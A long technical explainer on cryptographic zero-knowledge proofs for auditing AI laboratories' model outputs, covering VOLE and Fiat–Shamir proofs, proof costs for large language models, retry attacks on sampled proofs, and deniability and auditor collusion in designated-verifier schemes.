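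Much of Mystique's effort went into switching between two ways of writing numbers. Matrix products are easiest in arithmetic modulo a prime, whereas a step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is easier on individual bits. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, found that these non-linear steps took about eight minutes of a ResNet-101 inference in Mystique, over 80% of the total. (That implies a total of under ten minutes, so they were evidently not describing the 28-minute run.)

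The protocol replaces the bit-by-bit work with lookup tables. A table for every value of a 61-bit number would have about 2⁶¹ rows, so the prover splits each number into digits of 5 to 12 bits and looks up each digit in a small table. A dishonest prover could cheat by supplying the digits of a different number that is equal modulo the prime. For instance, 5 and 106 are equal modulo 101 and both fit in seven bits, so the prover could use the digits of 106 in place of 5 and get a different answer from the tables. The protocol therefore also proves that the digits represent a number smaller than the prime.

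With these tables, common non-linear functions ran 50 to 179 times faster than in Mystique, with somewhat less communication. A whole inference must speed up much less. If the non-linear steps take 80% of the time, removing them entirely makes the inference only five times faster, and the matrix products become the bottleneck. Peng and colleagues also list a second VOLE-based inference framework, by Lu and others, which combines lookups with proofs that numbers lie in a given range.

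Two papers from 2025 cover settings with several parties. *ZORRO* applies Wolverine, a slightly older VOLE-based protocol, to split learning, in which different parties train different parts of one model. The prover runs the protocol with two verifiers in parallel. *Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, describes a method that lets a party that has committed to a list of numbers create VOLE tags on that same list with many other parties. Ten auditors could then be sure that the laboratory had used the same weights with each of them. The method is 28 times as efficient as a 2021 protocol that used a separate zero-knowledge proof to open the commitment.

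*LogVOLE* (Ng, Rindal and Shah, 2026), the newest system, mainly reduces communication, because the prover no longer has to send a correction for every number it authenticates. For the product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a proof takes about four seconds of single-threaded computation and 226 kilobytes of communication. Sending one eight-byte correction for every entry of the three matrices would take about 25 megabytes. The reported speed is 9.0 million multiplications per second on a 16-core machine, close to QuickSilver's speed on four threads. The reported figures allow a statistical error of about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion, a much weaker guarantee than Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³.

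These results are still much too slow for the refusal test. A model with 32 billion weights performs at least 32 billion multiplications per token, which would take about an hour at *LogVOLE*'s rate if the prover checked them one by one. Shortcuts for matrix products greatly reduce this time, but authenticating the weights alone would take 41 minutes at the reported 12.9 million numbers per second. Sable, whose proofs anyone can check, needs 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of a model of that size, though it runs on a graphics processor. The advantage in proving speed that Weng described in 2024 may therefore no longer hold for large language models, because publicly verifiable systems for these models have recently received much more engineering work.

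### Communication, the verifier's work and new verifiers

In QuickSilver the prover sends about one field element for each multiplication. A billion multiplications in a 61-bit field therefore require about 7.6 gigabytes, which is easy to send within one data center but slow over an ordinary internet connection. In 2022, AntMan reduced the communication for C multiplications to roughly C^(3/4), but lost fast proving as a result, according to Lin, Xing and Yao. They offer two constructions in which the prover's work grows only in proportion to the computation, and communication grows more slowly than the computation. The first is for layered computations, a form that suits most neural networks.

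Even with less communication, the verifier has to carry a key through every addition and multiplication that the prover performs, so it does at least as much arithmetic as the model. Dittmer and colleagues estimate the work at less than five times that of the plain computation, ignoring additions and the preparation of the tags. A regulator who uses such a proof therefore saves no work over running the model itself, and gains only the ability to check a model whose weights it may not see. This could be acceptable for 1,000 test requests, since a regulator can rent the computers, but a journalist or a member of the public probably could not.

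Each additional verifier needs its own global key, tags and run of the proof. Two auditors could share a key to save time, but each would have to trust the other not to pass it to the laboratory. The non-interactive version of *LogVOLE* makes it easier for one verifier to check proofs from many provers. A regulator publishes parameters for a fixed Δ once, and each laboratory sends a single compact message to obtain its tags. This would save the regulator a separate setup for each laboratory, but a laboratory that learned Δ could forge its own proofs and help all the others forge theirs.

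An auditor who arrived a year later would need the laboratory's cooperation again, unless the laboratory had used Baum and colleagues' VOLE-in-the-head method, which produces publicly verifiable proofs.

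## Proofs that anyone can check

When a laboratory publishes one proof for everyone, no verifier sends it challenges as it builds the proof. It has to compute the challenges itself, using a method that prevents it from choosing their values.

### Hashing the transcript

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing each random challenge in an interactive proof with the output of a hash function. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything the two sides would have exchanged up to that point. In the matrix test, the prover would hash A, B and C to get r. Anyone who reads the proof can hash the same matrices, confirm that r is correct, and compare A(Br) with Cr.

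In the live test, the prover could not cheat because it had to fix C before it saw r. Hashing has nearly the same effect. If a prover computes r and then alters C to suit it, hashing the new C gives a different r. The prover can keep trying, but it can't predict the new challenge each try will produce.

In a protocol with many rounds, each challenge must depend on all the earlier messages. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification for internet protocols, describes a general procedure for this, built on an object with two operations. "Absorb" mixes a message into a running state, and "squeeze" produces output from that state. The prover absorbs each message it would have sent and squeezes out a challenge whenever the verifier would have replied.

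The hash must cover the statement as well as the messages. In the refusal test, the statement consists of the commitment to the weights, the prompts and seeds, the detector and the number 950. If the hash left them out, the laboratory could choose some of them after seeing the challenges. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that proves answers from commercial language models by checking only random samples of the computation. The hash that selects the samples covers the whole visible answer, so the provider cannot choose the answer's wording after learning which parts the proof will check.

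This method works only for public-coin proofs, because a prover that computes a challenge also knows it. This is harmless in GKR, since a live verifier would send the prover each challenge at the same point anyway. In a VOLE-based proof, however, the verifier's global key Δ must stay secret. A prover that computed Δ by hashing at the start could make a valid tag for any false number.

### VOLE-in-the-head

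Baum and colleagues solve this problem by revealing the secret Δ only at the end. To make that possible, the prover first commits to material for every value Δ might take.

A small example modulo 5 shows how this produces VOLE tags. For one private number x, the prover picks five random numbers t₀ to t₄, say 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2, and commits to each separately. Their sum is x, and the tag M is the sum of the products i·tᵢ. Here x is 12, or 2 modulo 5, and M is 23, or 3 modulo 5.

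Suppose Δ is then chosen to be 3. The prover opens every commitment except the one to t₃, and the verifier computes its key K by adding up tᵢ(i − 3) for the four numbers it can see. It does not need t₃, which would be multiplied by zero. The total is −13, which is 2 modulo 5. This matches M − Δx = 3 − 6 = −3, which is also 2 modulo 5. The verifier still cannot work out x, because the unopened t₃ could have any value, and each would give a different x.

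The prover can compute Δ by hashing, because it has fixed everything else by the time it learns Δ. A prover that guessed Δ in advance could cheat, and with five possible values it would guess correctly one time in five. Practical versions use more values and repeat the construction. With 256 values and 16 repetitions, the chance of guessing every Δ is 2⁻¹²⁸. In each repetition, the prover derives all 256 strings from one seed in a binary tree, so it can reveal 255 of them by sending only eight nodes.

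The main drawback is a longer proof. In arithmetic on single bits, the prover sends 16 bits for each multiplication at an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, or 5 bits at 2⁻⁴⁰, while the best designated-verifier protocols need one bit. In a large field, the prover sends the three elements per multiplication given earlier at the stricter level, but only two at the looser level. At the stricter level, a billion multiplications would take about 24 gigabytes instead of eight. In return, the proof needs only a secure hash function and no longer relies on the hardness of learning parity with noise. Baum and colleagues expect the single-bit version to run at least as fast as QuickSilver.

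Their own application is a digital signature of 5.6 to 6.6 kilobytes, which proves that the signer knows a secret key. A statement about a language model's computation is much larger. If the prover sent just one eight-byte number for each of 32 billion private weights, those numbers would take 256 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of all 1,000 Sable proofs in the refusal test. VOLE-in-the-head in its present form is therefore probably a poor choice for large models.

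### Relying on a hash function instead of a verifier

Anyone who relies on a Fiat–Shamir proof must trust the hash function to be as good as an honest verifier's random choices. The usual security arguments rely on the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as truly random. But a truly random function would be far too long to write down, and a real hash function is a short public program. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov note in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that there is no general security proof based on a well-studied mathematical problem instead, although cryptographers believe that Fiat–Shamir proofs are secure in practice.

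Researchers have known for two decades that a security proof in the random oracle model does not guarantee security with a real hash function. Goldwasser and Kalai showed in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* that some secure three-message identification schemes become insecure signature schemes under the transform, whatever the hash function. They had designed those schemes to fail, so most practitioners did not worry about them.

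In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found the same kind of failure in a standard proof system based on GKR. For any hash function, there is a program for which a dishonest prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. They also showed that any program has an equivalent version with this defect, so knowing what a program computes does not rule it out. Ciobotaru and colleagues point out that the failure occurs even when the hash covers the full statement. The interactive protocol with a live verifier remains sound.

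The result is relevant to the refusal test because many provers for neural networks build on GKR. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. But a reader replied that at least one company, Polyhedra, which builds infrastructure for such proofs, had applied mitigations.

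Schneier is probably right about ordinary models, because the known failures require a specially built program, and a transformer with a simple refusal detector is not such a program. But a regulator should not have to take the laboratory's word for this. If an independent party writes the equations for the network and the detector, the laboratory supplies only the weights and has much less opportunity to cheat.

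Designers can also keep the hash function that generates the challenges out of the computation they prove. Proofs in FlashProve-Next contain hash calculations that use Poseidon2, a function that can be expressed efficiently in field arithmetic, while the challenges come from a separate standard hash function. Song still needs an extra assumption about Poseidon2 and describes it as a heuristic. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) work toward a more general remedy, a version of the transform meant to stay secure with a real hash function.

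Recursive proofs are harder to secure. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* splits a network into many small pieces, proves each one, and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. The final proof is the same size however large the model is. The system targets DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. To merge two proofs, the prover must prove that it checked both, so the program being proved must include the hash function. The ordinary random oracle model does not cover this case because it treats the hash function as truly random, and a truly random function has no short program to include.

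### Correct software and honest setup

A mistake in the verifier's software can invalidate these guarantees. During an audit in September 2023, Ciobotaru and colleagues found that a verifier nearing release computed its last challenge without hashing all of the prover's messages. A dishonest prover could have made that verifier accept any false statement, with no chance of failure. The developers fixed the flaw the following month. Such a flaw is especially serious for public proofs because the regulator, the auditor and the journalist may all run the same software, and would then all accept the same false proof.

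The software must also tie the proof to the right claim. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models, which score other models' answers. They wrapped a generic inference proof so that it could be checked on a blockchain, then changed details around it, such as which request or model the score belonged to. The proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution. Their own system binds these details to the proof and rejected every substitution they tried. In the refusal test, a similar gap might let a laboratory attach a valid proof for an older model to the announcement of a new one.

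Computer-checked mathematics helps, but most of it does not cover the software people run. Kim's error bounds for GKR apply only to the interactive protocol. Kim also describes work on another proof system, Longfellow. That work covers a model of Longfellow's non-interactive verifier but assumes the equations are correct. Song's 696 computer-checked definitions and theorems cover much of FlashProve-Next, including its sample counts, but they assume that its polynomial commitment is secure and are not fully connected to the equations the prover uses.

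Some systems also require a trusted setup. A common example is the KZG commitment scheme. Someone picks a secret number x and disguises each of its powers (x, x², x³ and so on) as a point on an elliptic curve, then publishes the points. A prover can combine these points to compute a disguised f(x) for any polynomial f up to a certain degree. The result is a single point, which serves as the commitment to f. Anyone who knew x could convince a verifier of false values of f, so the scheme is safe only if whoever picked x deleted it and nobody can compute it from the published points.

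Groth16, which gives very short proofs, needs a new setup for every program, so even a small change to the refusal detector would require another. PLONK needs only one for all programs up to a given size, and others can update it by mixing in secrets of their own. A forger would then need every participant's secret, so a regulator who took part and deleted its own would not have to trust anyone else. FlashProve and FlashProve-Next use commitments based on hash functions, which involve no such secret.

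### The cost of private retries

A laboratory that computes its own challenges can discard failed attempts in private and publish only one that succeeds, whereas a live verifier would notice each failure.

Suppose a proof checks random parts of a computation, and enough of the computation is wrong that each check finds an error with probability 1/2. A dishonest prover passes k independent checks with probability 1/2ᵏ. If it can try Q times, its chance of passing at least once is no more than the sum of its chances on each try, or

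Q/2ᵏ.

To keep a cheating prover's chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the number of checks k must be at least 40 + log₂Q, where Q is the number of attempts. That means 40 checks if the prover gets a single live attempt and 104 if it can make 2⁶⁴ attempts in private. Each doubling of Q adds one check, so designers can allow for a very large number of retries with a moderate number of extra checks. But with only 40 checks, a prover making a billion attempts per second would expect to succeed after about 18 minutes.

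Very small samples give almost no protection against a prover that can retry privately until it gets a favourable choice. Song describes SLP, a system that proves 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B, only three of them chosen at random. Finding a favourable choice takes 12.5 milliseconds, so SLP has to get its challenges from an outside source.

Retries also affect proofs that cover the whole computation. A prover can keep its earlier messages and retry any round in the hope of a favorable challenge. Song therefore multiplies the number of attempts by the largest error probability of any round. If the same rule holds for Sable, whose error is 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, 2⁶⁴ attempts would raise its total error to about 2⁻³⁹. FlashProve-Next draws its challenges from a field of about 2¹⁹² elements because Song found that a field of 2¹²⁸ would leave too little margin in some rounds.

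### FlashProve-Next with and without an outside seed

FlashProve-Next has a public mode and an external-seed mode, which account for retries differently. In both modes, the provider runs its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the proof shows whether sampled steps are correct within known rounding limits. FlashProve-Next therefore doesn't need the integer version of the model that Sable and FlashProve require.

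The samples come from three pools: computation on the input, computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. In public mode, the prover computes the challenges by hashing, and anyone can check the result. Each pool needs 105 samples instead of 104, because Song reserves half the permitted error for failures other than missed samples.

In external-seed mode, the provider finishes its answer, then sends the client or auditor a short hash that fixes it. The auditor records this hash and only then releases an unpredictable seed, which determines the samples. The provider cannot search through millions of possible samples on its own, so Song allows for only 2³⁰ attempts. An outsider who relies on the result must trust that the auditor released the seed only after recording the hash.

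The two modes also have different target error levels, so their sample counts are not directly comparable. Song's figures for other settings can be used to separate the two effects.

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Error at most | Samples per pool | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public mode | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 105 | 315 |
| Fewer attempts, same error | 2³⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 71 | 213 |
| External-seed mode | 2³⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 51 | 153 |

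The external seed saves 102 samples by limiting retries. Accepting an error of about one in a million instead of one in a trillion saves the other 60.

Both modes are much less strict than these probabilities suggest, because by default they guarantee only that less than half of the computation in each pool is wrong. A provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. This is a serious weakness in a refusal test because a laboratory might need to change only a few words for the detector to count a harmful answer as a refusal. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples in public mode and makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, an apology would easily fit in a tenth of a long answer, so a proof of the whole computation would suit this audit better.

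### What public proofs cost in 2025 and 2026

Proving a language model's output still takes far longer than producing it. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured zkGPT, a 2025 system, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds it took to run the model.

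Memory was the main bottleneck. Using more than 16 threads gave no further speedup because the threads were waiting for data, and a sequence of 256 tokens needed 532 gigabytes of memory. Sanjaya and colleagues divide the model and the input into parts and commit to the values at the boundaries, which lets them prove all the parts at the same time. This makes proving up to 6.84 times faster. Proving the parts one after another instead takes up to 8.1 times less memory.

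Newer systems for larger models mostly use graphics processors. The table compares some of them. Its figures for Sable and FlashProve follow from the measurements given earlier.

| System | Computation proved | Proving time | Checking time | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One score from a reward model with 1, 3 or 8 billion weights, 128–1,024 tokens | 49.8–206.1 s | 1.94–5.11 s | Auditors see some information about the weights |
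| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | About 18 s | Each proof leaks a little |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | 17 s | Hidden |
| FlashProve-Next, public mode | Samples from a 152-token run of Qwen3-0.6B | 3,878 s | 12.0 s | Hidden |
| FlashProve-Next, external-seed mode | Samples from one answer by Qwen3-0.6B | 570 s | 10.8 s | Designed to hide them; the security proof for this version is unfinished |

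These times come from different machines and from proofs of different claims. A reward model, for example, processes a finished answer once and returns a single score, so its proof doesn't have to cover the choice of each new word. Liao and colleagues consider their system suitable for delayed audits and payments rather than immediate replies.

FlashProve is the fastest system in the table for its model size, but Song puts its proving time per graphics processor at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial setup takes to read the same input. At that speed, a laboratory could more easily prove a test of 1,000 requests than every customer's request.

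FlashProve-Next is slow, even though it checks only samples of a model with 0.6 billion weights, because it also hides the model's architecture, private instructions and hidden reasoning, and has to prove exact rounding limits for floating-point arithmetic. At the public-mode speed, proving 1,000 answers of this length would take about 45 days on one graphics card. The recorded run used slightly weaker settings than the final design requires.

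The external-seed proof was nearly seven times faster, but only part of the gain comes from checking fewer samples, because Song also used a newer graphics card and a redesigned prover. The proof also shrank from 150 megabytes to about eight. Generating it still took roughly 103 times as long as producing the answer, so Song suggests that providers commit to every response but prove only a random 1%.

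### How long a proof stays convincing

If an auditor checks the refusal count in a live run in 2026, and someone breaks the hash function behind the laboratory's commitment in 2036, the auditor still has good reason to believe the result. To cheat, the laboratory would have had to break the hash function during the 2026 run.

If the hash function behind a stored proof has been broken by 2036, someone who first receives the file that year cannot tell from its contents whether the laboratory made it in 2026 or forged it after the break. A trusted setup adds another risk, because anyone who worked out the secret x from the published points could forge new proofs for every statement that relies on that setup. A large quantum computer could find x by efficiently solving the elliptic-curve problem that protects it. Systems based only on hash functions should resist quantum attacks better, although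 Song does not claim a proof that FlashProve-Next is secure against them.

A forger with more time can also make more attempts. At a trillion hashes per second, 2⁶⁴ attempts take about seven months. Someone forging an old proof has years to work on it and can use faster computers than the designers expected.

A reliable date solves most of these problems. If the regulator archived the proof in 2026, or several newspapers printed its hash that year, a reader in 2036 only needs to know that nobody could forge such proofs in 2026. But the date must not depend on the same broken cryptography. A digitally signed timestamp doesn't help once anyone can forge the signature. Archivists can avoid this by adding a new timestamp, with newer cryptography, before the old one becomes unsafe.

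Even a reliable date on a stored proof can mislead. Suppose an AI laboratory finds a mathematical flaw in some widely used cryptography while testing an unreleased model, and announces it a few months later without naming the algorithm. Readers would not know which stored proofs to doubt.

Even if the same laboratory had archived a proof a month before the announcement, it could have used the flaw to forge that proof while nobody outside the laboratory knew of it. An early date protects readers only if the prover did not yet know of a weakness, and a laboratory whose models are good at mathematics might be among the first to find one.

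A public audit should therefore keep proofs in dated archives and record which hash function, commitment scheme and setup each one used. If the verifier's software turns out to be faulty, anyone can check the stored proofs again with a corrected version.

Later discoveries could also break the cryptography that some systems use to hide the laboratory's weights, which have to stay secret for as long as they are valuable. After a live run, the laboratory can at least ask the auditor to delete the transcript, but it cannot take back a published proof. Anyone who kept a copy could try to extract information about the weights years later.

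## Why one verifier's conviction does not pass to others

A laboratory that doesn't want a permanent proof in circulation can prove its 950 refusals to the auditor alone. The auditor may keep every message and show them to anyone, but the messages can still be worthless as evidence because the auditor could have written them without the laboratory's help.

### The simulation argument

Quisquater, Guillou and Berson explain why with a story in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*. A cave forks into two passages, joined at the far end by a door that opens only to magic words. Mick Ali knows the words and wants to convince a television reporter of this without revealing them. He walks down one passage unseen. The reporter then comes to the fork, tosses a coin to choose which passage he should return by, and calls out the result. If Mick is in the other passage, he has to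 use the door. They film this forty times and he succeeds every time. Someone who didn't know the words would have about a one in a trillion chance of doing the same.

A rival reporter films an actor who does not know the words. The actor fails about half the time, so the rival keeps filming until there are forty successes, then cuts the failures. This tape and the genuine one both end up in court, and the experts cannot tell which is genuine.

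The verifier could have produced the transcript alone, and an outsider cannot tell a made-up transcript from a real one. The outsider therefore has only the verifier's word that the statement is true. The reporter who tossed the coin still has good reason to believe Mick, because that reporter knows the calls were random and that nobody edited the tape.

The claim that the verifier could have made the transcript comes from the definition of zero knowledge. To show that a proof reveals nothing about the witness, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces realistic transcripts without the witness. If the auditor could get the same messages from a simulator, it learned nothing about the weights from the laboratory. In *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*, Pass calls a protocol deniable if it is zero-knowledge and the verifier can run the simulator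 itself.

Some simulators have powers that no real verifier has. In the random oracle model, the simulator can choose the hash function's outputs, so it can pick a challenge first and then set the hash function to return it. An auditor cannot do this with a real hash function. A Fiat–Shamir proof can therefore be zero-knowledge and still convince everyone who receives a copy. Pass shows that two messages are necessary and sufficient for a deniable proof in this model. With only one message, the verifier needs some other advantage over outsiders, such as a registered key.

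The rival reporter's editing works because a coin has only two sides. In a live GKR run each challenge can take about 2¹²⁴ values, so an auditor could not keep guessing until it got them right. Quisquater and colleagues describe another method, in which the rival and the actor agree on all forty calls before filming. If the proof is zero-knowledge, an auditor can likewise choose its challenges first and then invent messages that fit them. But this imitates only an auditor whose challenges do not depend on the laboratory's messages. If the auditor secretly hashed those messages to get its challenges, this method does not make the run deniable.

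### "The statement is true, or I am Bob"

*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) shows how to let the verifier forge a proof even when the proof is a single message. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, but not Cindy, that a statement is true. She proves that either the statement is true or she knows Bob's secret key. Bob knows that he did not make the proof and believes that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that the statement is true. Cindy learns only that the proof came from someone who could prove the statement or from someone with Bob's key.

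In the refusal test, the laboratory would prove that either its committed model refused at least 950 of the 1,000 requests or the laboratory knows the auditor's secret key.

The 1996 method uses a trapdoor commitment, which binds everyone except the holder of a secret. Bob has a secret number x and publishes y = gˣ. To commit to a number w, Alice picks a random r and sends gʷ · yʳ. She opens the commitment by revealing w and r.

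Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 23, g is 4 and Bob's secret is 3, so his public key is 4³, or 18. Alice commits to w = 5 with r = 4, so her commitment is 4⁵ × 18⁴ = 2. Bob can open the same commitment as 9 by giving r = 10, because 4⁹ × 18¹⁰ is also 2. He finds this r by solving 9 + 3r = 5 + 3 × 4 modulo 11, since the powers of 4 repeat after 11 steps. Alice would need Bob's secret to do the same, and in a group of realistic size she could not compute it from his public key.

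This makes a proof forgeable. For example, the earlier proof that the prover knows the secret number behind h has a first message a, a challenge e and an answer d. The Fiat–Shamir transform normally stops a forger from choosing e and d first, because e is the hash of a. In the 1996 version, Alice also commits to a number w, hashes the commitment together with a, and uses the hash plus w as her challenge. She has to fix w before she sees the hash, so she cannot control the sum. But Bob can choose e and d first, compute the a that fits, and hash it with a commitment. He then opens the commitment to the w that makes the sum equal e, which gives him a forgery that looks exactly like one of Alice's proofs.

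Jakobsson and colleagues designed designated-verifier proofs for undeniable signatures, which nobody can check without the signer's help. Li and Zhang's *Designated-Verifier zk-SNARKs Made Easy* applies the same idea to proofs of arbitrary computations. The prover shows that either the original computation succeeds or the prover knows the verifier's secret key. Checking a common type of key adds about 95,000 equations. For a computation of about a million equations, this raised the proving time with Groth16 from 22.9 to 24.9 seconds. With Aurora, which needs no trusted setup, the time rose from 552 to 1,003 seconds, because Aurora rounds the number of equations up to a power of two and the extra equations pushed the total to the next power.

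For a language model, 95,000 more equations would hardly matter unless they crossed such a threshold. But to forge a proof, the auditor would have to run a prover of the same size. An outsider who knew that the auditor owned only a laptop might reasonably believe that the laboratory had made the proof. This inference would probably fail if the auditor could rent computers.

### A stricter definition than needing a key

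Under the 1996 definition, Bob is a designated verifier if, for any way he could use Alice's proof to persuade Cindy, there is a procedure he could carry out without Alice whose transcript Cindy cannot tell apart from the real one. This must hold even if Bob cooperates with Cindy and tells her all his secrets. *Deniable Authentication when Signing Keys Leak* (Chakraborty, Hofheinz and colleagues) describes the same guarantee for private messages. Even if the recipient hands over his secret key, an outsider has to consider that he may have made everything up.

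Many later papers use a much weaker definition. Quach and colleagues, for example, call a proof designated-verifier if checking it requires a secret key. Li and Zhang show that such a proof can still convince others. Suppose the laboratory encrypts a publicly verifiable proof so that only the auditor can read it. This meets the definition, because the auditor needs a secret key to check the proof, but the auditor can give that key to a journalist, who can then decrypt the proof and check it. The journalist has every reason to believe the result, because the key does not help anyone forge a proof. A laboratory that wants to keep its results from spreading should therefore ask whether the auditor can forge proofs, as well as whether outsiders can check them.

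Even the 1996 definition assumes that Cindy does not trust Bob to refrain from forgery. Jakobsson and colleagues argue that if she did, she could take his word for the statement. But if a hacker stole the transcript from an auditor that everyone considers honest, readers would believe it even though the auditor had never vouched for it. The appendix to the 1996 paper therefore defines a stronger property for this case. Alice encrypts her messages with Bob's public key, and an honest Bob never decrypts them for anyone else, so a thief gets only strings that look random. Li and Zhang also use the word "strong", but they mean that the protection survives the loss of the verifier's key.

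### When the verifier cannot forge

The argument fails if the verifier can show that he was unable to make the transcript. Bob could, for example, make his public key by hashing a newspaper headline, which would show Cindy that nobody knows the matching secret key. He could still check Alice's proof, but neither he nor Alice could have forged it, so Cindy would believe it too. Alice can prevent this by making Bob prove that he knows his secret key before she proves anything to him.

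Bob and Cindy might also create his key together, each keeping half of the secret. Bob could not forge a proof without Cindy's half, and she would know she had never given it to him. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest two defences. Bob could prove to the agency that registers his key that he knows all of it, in a setting such as a smart card where he cannot consult anyone else. Or he could give the agency the whole key, but then everyone would have to trust the agency not to leak or misuse it.

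Liskov and Micali, in *Online-Untransferable Signatures*, consider an even simpler way to pass on conviction, in which Bob forwards each of Alice's messages to Cindy and returns Cindy's replies as his own. If nothing distinguishes Bob from Cindy, she learns whatever a legitimate verifier would learn. Their solution assumes that Bob and Cindy were not yet conspiring when Bob registered his key. For AI audits, it would probably help to register auditors' keys before anyone knows which laboratory each auditor will inspect.

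Several hidden verifiers can also share one run without trusting one another. Yvo Desmedt and Moti Yung proposed this attack on undeniable signatures in 1991, with the hidden verifiers choosing the challenge together. Chaum replied in *Some Weaknesses of "Weaknesses of Undeniable Signatures"* (1991) that the attack would not work. In the signature protocol, anyone who knows the two random numbers used to form the challenge can compute an acceptable answer without the signer, so any of the hidden verifiers could deceive the others.

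Jakobsson's *Blackmailing using Undeniable Signatures* repaired the attack by changing the order of events. Each hidden verifier picks secret random numbers and contributes to a joint challenge. The visible verifier, who talks to the signer, must commit to the signer's answer before the others reveal their numbers. Nobody could have calculated that answer without knowing all the numbers, so every participant has reason to believe it came from the signer. The visible verifier can then blackmail the signer by threatening to open the commitment, which would convince all the signer's enemies at once.

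The same could happen in an ordinary live GKR run. A journalist and a rival company could each commit to a random number for every round. After both had received the laboratory's message, they would reveal their numbers, and the auditor would send the sum to the laboratory as the challenge. The laboratory would see ordinary random challenges and think it had convinced only the auditor. The 1996 construction blocks this attack as long as the auditor knows its whole key, because the auditor could then have answered any challenge itself, whoever chose it.

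Jakobsson and colleagues exclude two extreme cases. In one, Bob gives Cindy all his secrets and then destroys himself, so that she in effect becomes Bob. In the other, Cindy locks Bob up throughout the proof and controls every calculation he makes. An authority that took over the auditor's computers before the run began would be in a position similar to Cindy's, and no choice of proof would stop it from learning the result.

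Modern hardware makes such control much easier to arrange. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) shows that trusted hardware can defeat deniable messaging. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the program it is running. An auditor could keep its key inside such a chip and run a program there that uses the key to check proofs but never to forge them. An outsider who trusts the chip's manufacturer would then believe the auditor's transcript, even if the laboratory had chosen the proof because it was deniable.

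### A bribed auditor and a hostile one

Suppose the model refused only 900 requests, and the laboratory pays the auditor to certify 950. The auditor can leak its challenges or its secret key to the laboratory, or skip the proof and sign the certificate anyway. In each case, the regulator and the public see what they would have seen after an honest audit.

Soundness protects a verifier from a dishonest prover, but it does not protect outsiders if the two collude. If a member of the public thinks there is a 1% chance that the auditor acting as verifier took a bribe, reducing the proof's soundness error from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰³ does not lower that 1%.

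Systems that prove what a website sent to a user have the same problem. TLSNotary's *public verifiability* (2026) explains that the verifier takes part in the session and could have helped to fabricate it, so everyone else has to trust the verifier. According to TLSNotary, this is true of every current protocol of its kind. Because TLSNotary does not remove this need for trust, its documentation recommends adding a separate protocol when blockchain users rely on the result and the stakes are high. *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also identifies collusion between prover and verifier as a weakness of these designs and proposes a design that reduces it.

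Conversely, a hostile auditor can announce that the proof failed even though the model refused 950 requests and the proof was valid. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, describe this problem for cryptographic protocols in general. If Bob says he caught Alice cheating, a third person cannot tell whether she cheated or Bob invented the evidence to damage her reputation.

The laboratory has a better remedy here than the public has against a bribed auditor, because it can prove the same true count to someone else. The public can discover a false certificate through a new test only if the laboratory agrees to take one or a regulator can force it to.

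### What signatures, recordings and a second audit repair

If the laboratory signs all its messages, a hostile auditor can no longer forge bad messages in its name. In a public-coin run where both sides sign every message, including the challenges, a judge can repeat the final check and see whether the laboratory's answers fail.

Asharov and Orlandi explain why signatures alone are not enough to prove cheating to a judge. A cheating prover can stop before it signs anything incriminating. If it can answer only one of two possible challenges and the verifier sends the other, it can disconnect and blame the network. The verifier will suspect cheating but have no signed wrong answer to show the judge. A hostile verifier could also disconnect and accuse the prover of having done it.

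In signed oblivious transfer, the prover signs answers to both possible challenges, and the verifier receives one of them without the prover learning which. The prover therefore cannot wait to see the challenge before deciding whether to quit. If the answer is wrong, the verifier has signed evidence that anyone can check. The signature must also cover the challenge. Otherwise the prover could give the same plausible answer to both challenges, and a judge could not tell that the answer was wrong for the challenge the verifier chose.

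A verifier can also lie about its own secret key. In the earlier VOLE example, the laboratory reveals x = 5 with the tag 12, and the auditor's key is 29. The numbers are correct, but the auditor could tell a judge that its key was 30 and that the check had failed. The laboratory's signature does not help, since only the auditor knows the key. Asharov and Orlandi describe a similar attack, in which a dishonest party substitutes a different decryption key to make an innocent party's signed messages look illegal. An auditor could commit to its keys before the laboratory answers, but opening the commitments for a judge might reveal private data. Asharov and Orlandi require that evidence of cheating reveal nothing about the honest party's data and be impossible to fabricate against an innocent party.

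Evidence that anyone can check also makes cheating less attractive. Suppose cheating succeeds unless the verifier catches it, which happens with probability ε. If honest behaviour is worth H to the prover, successful cheating C and being caught F, honesty pays better when

ε > (C − H)/(C − F).

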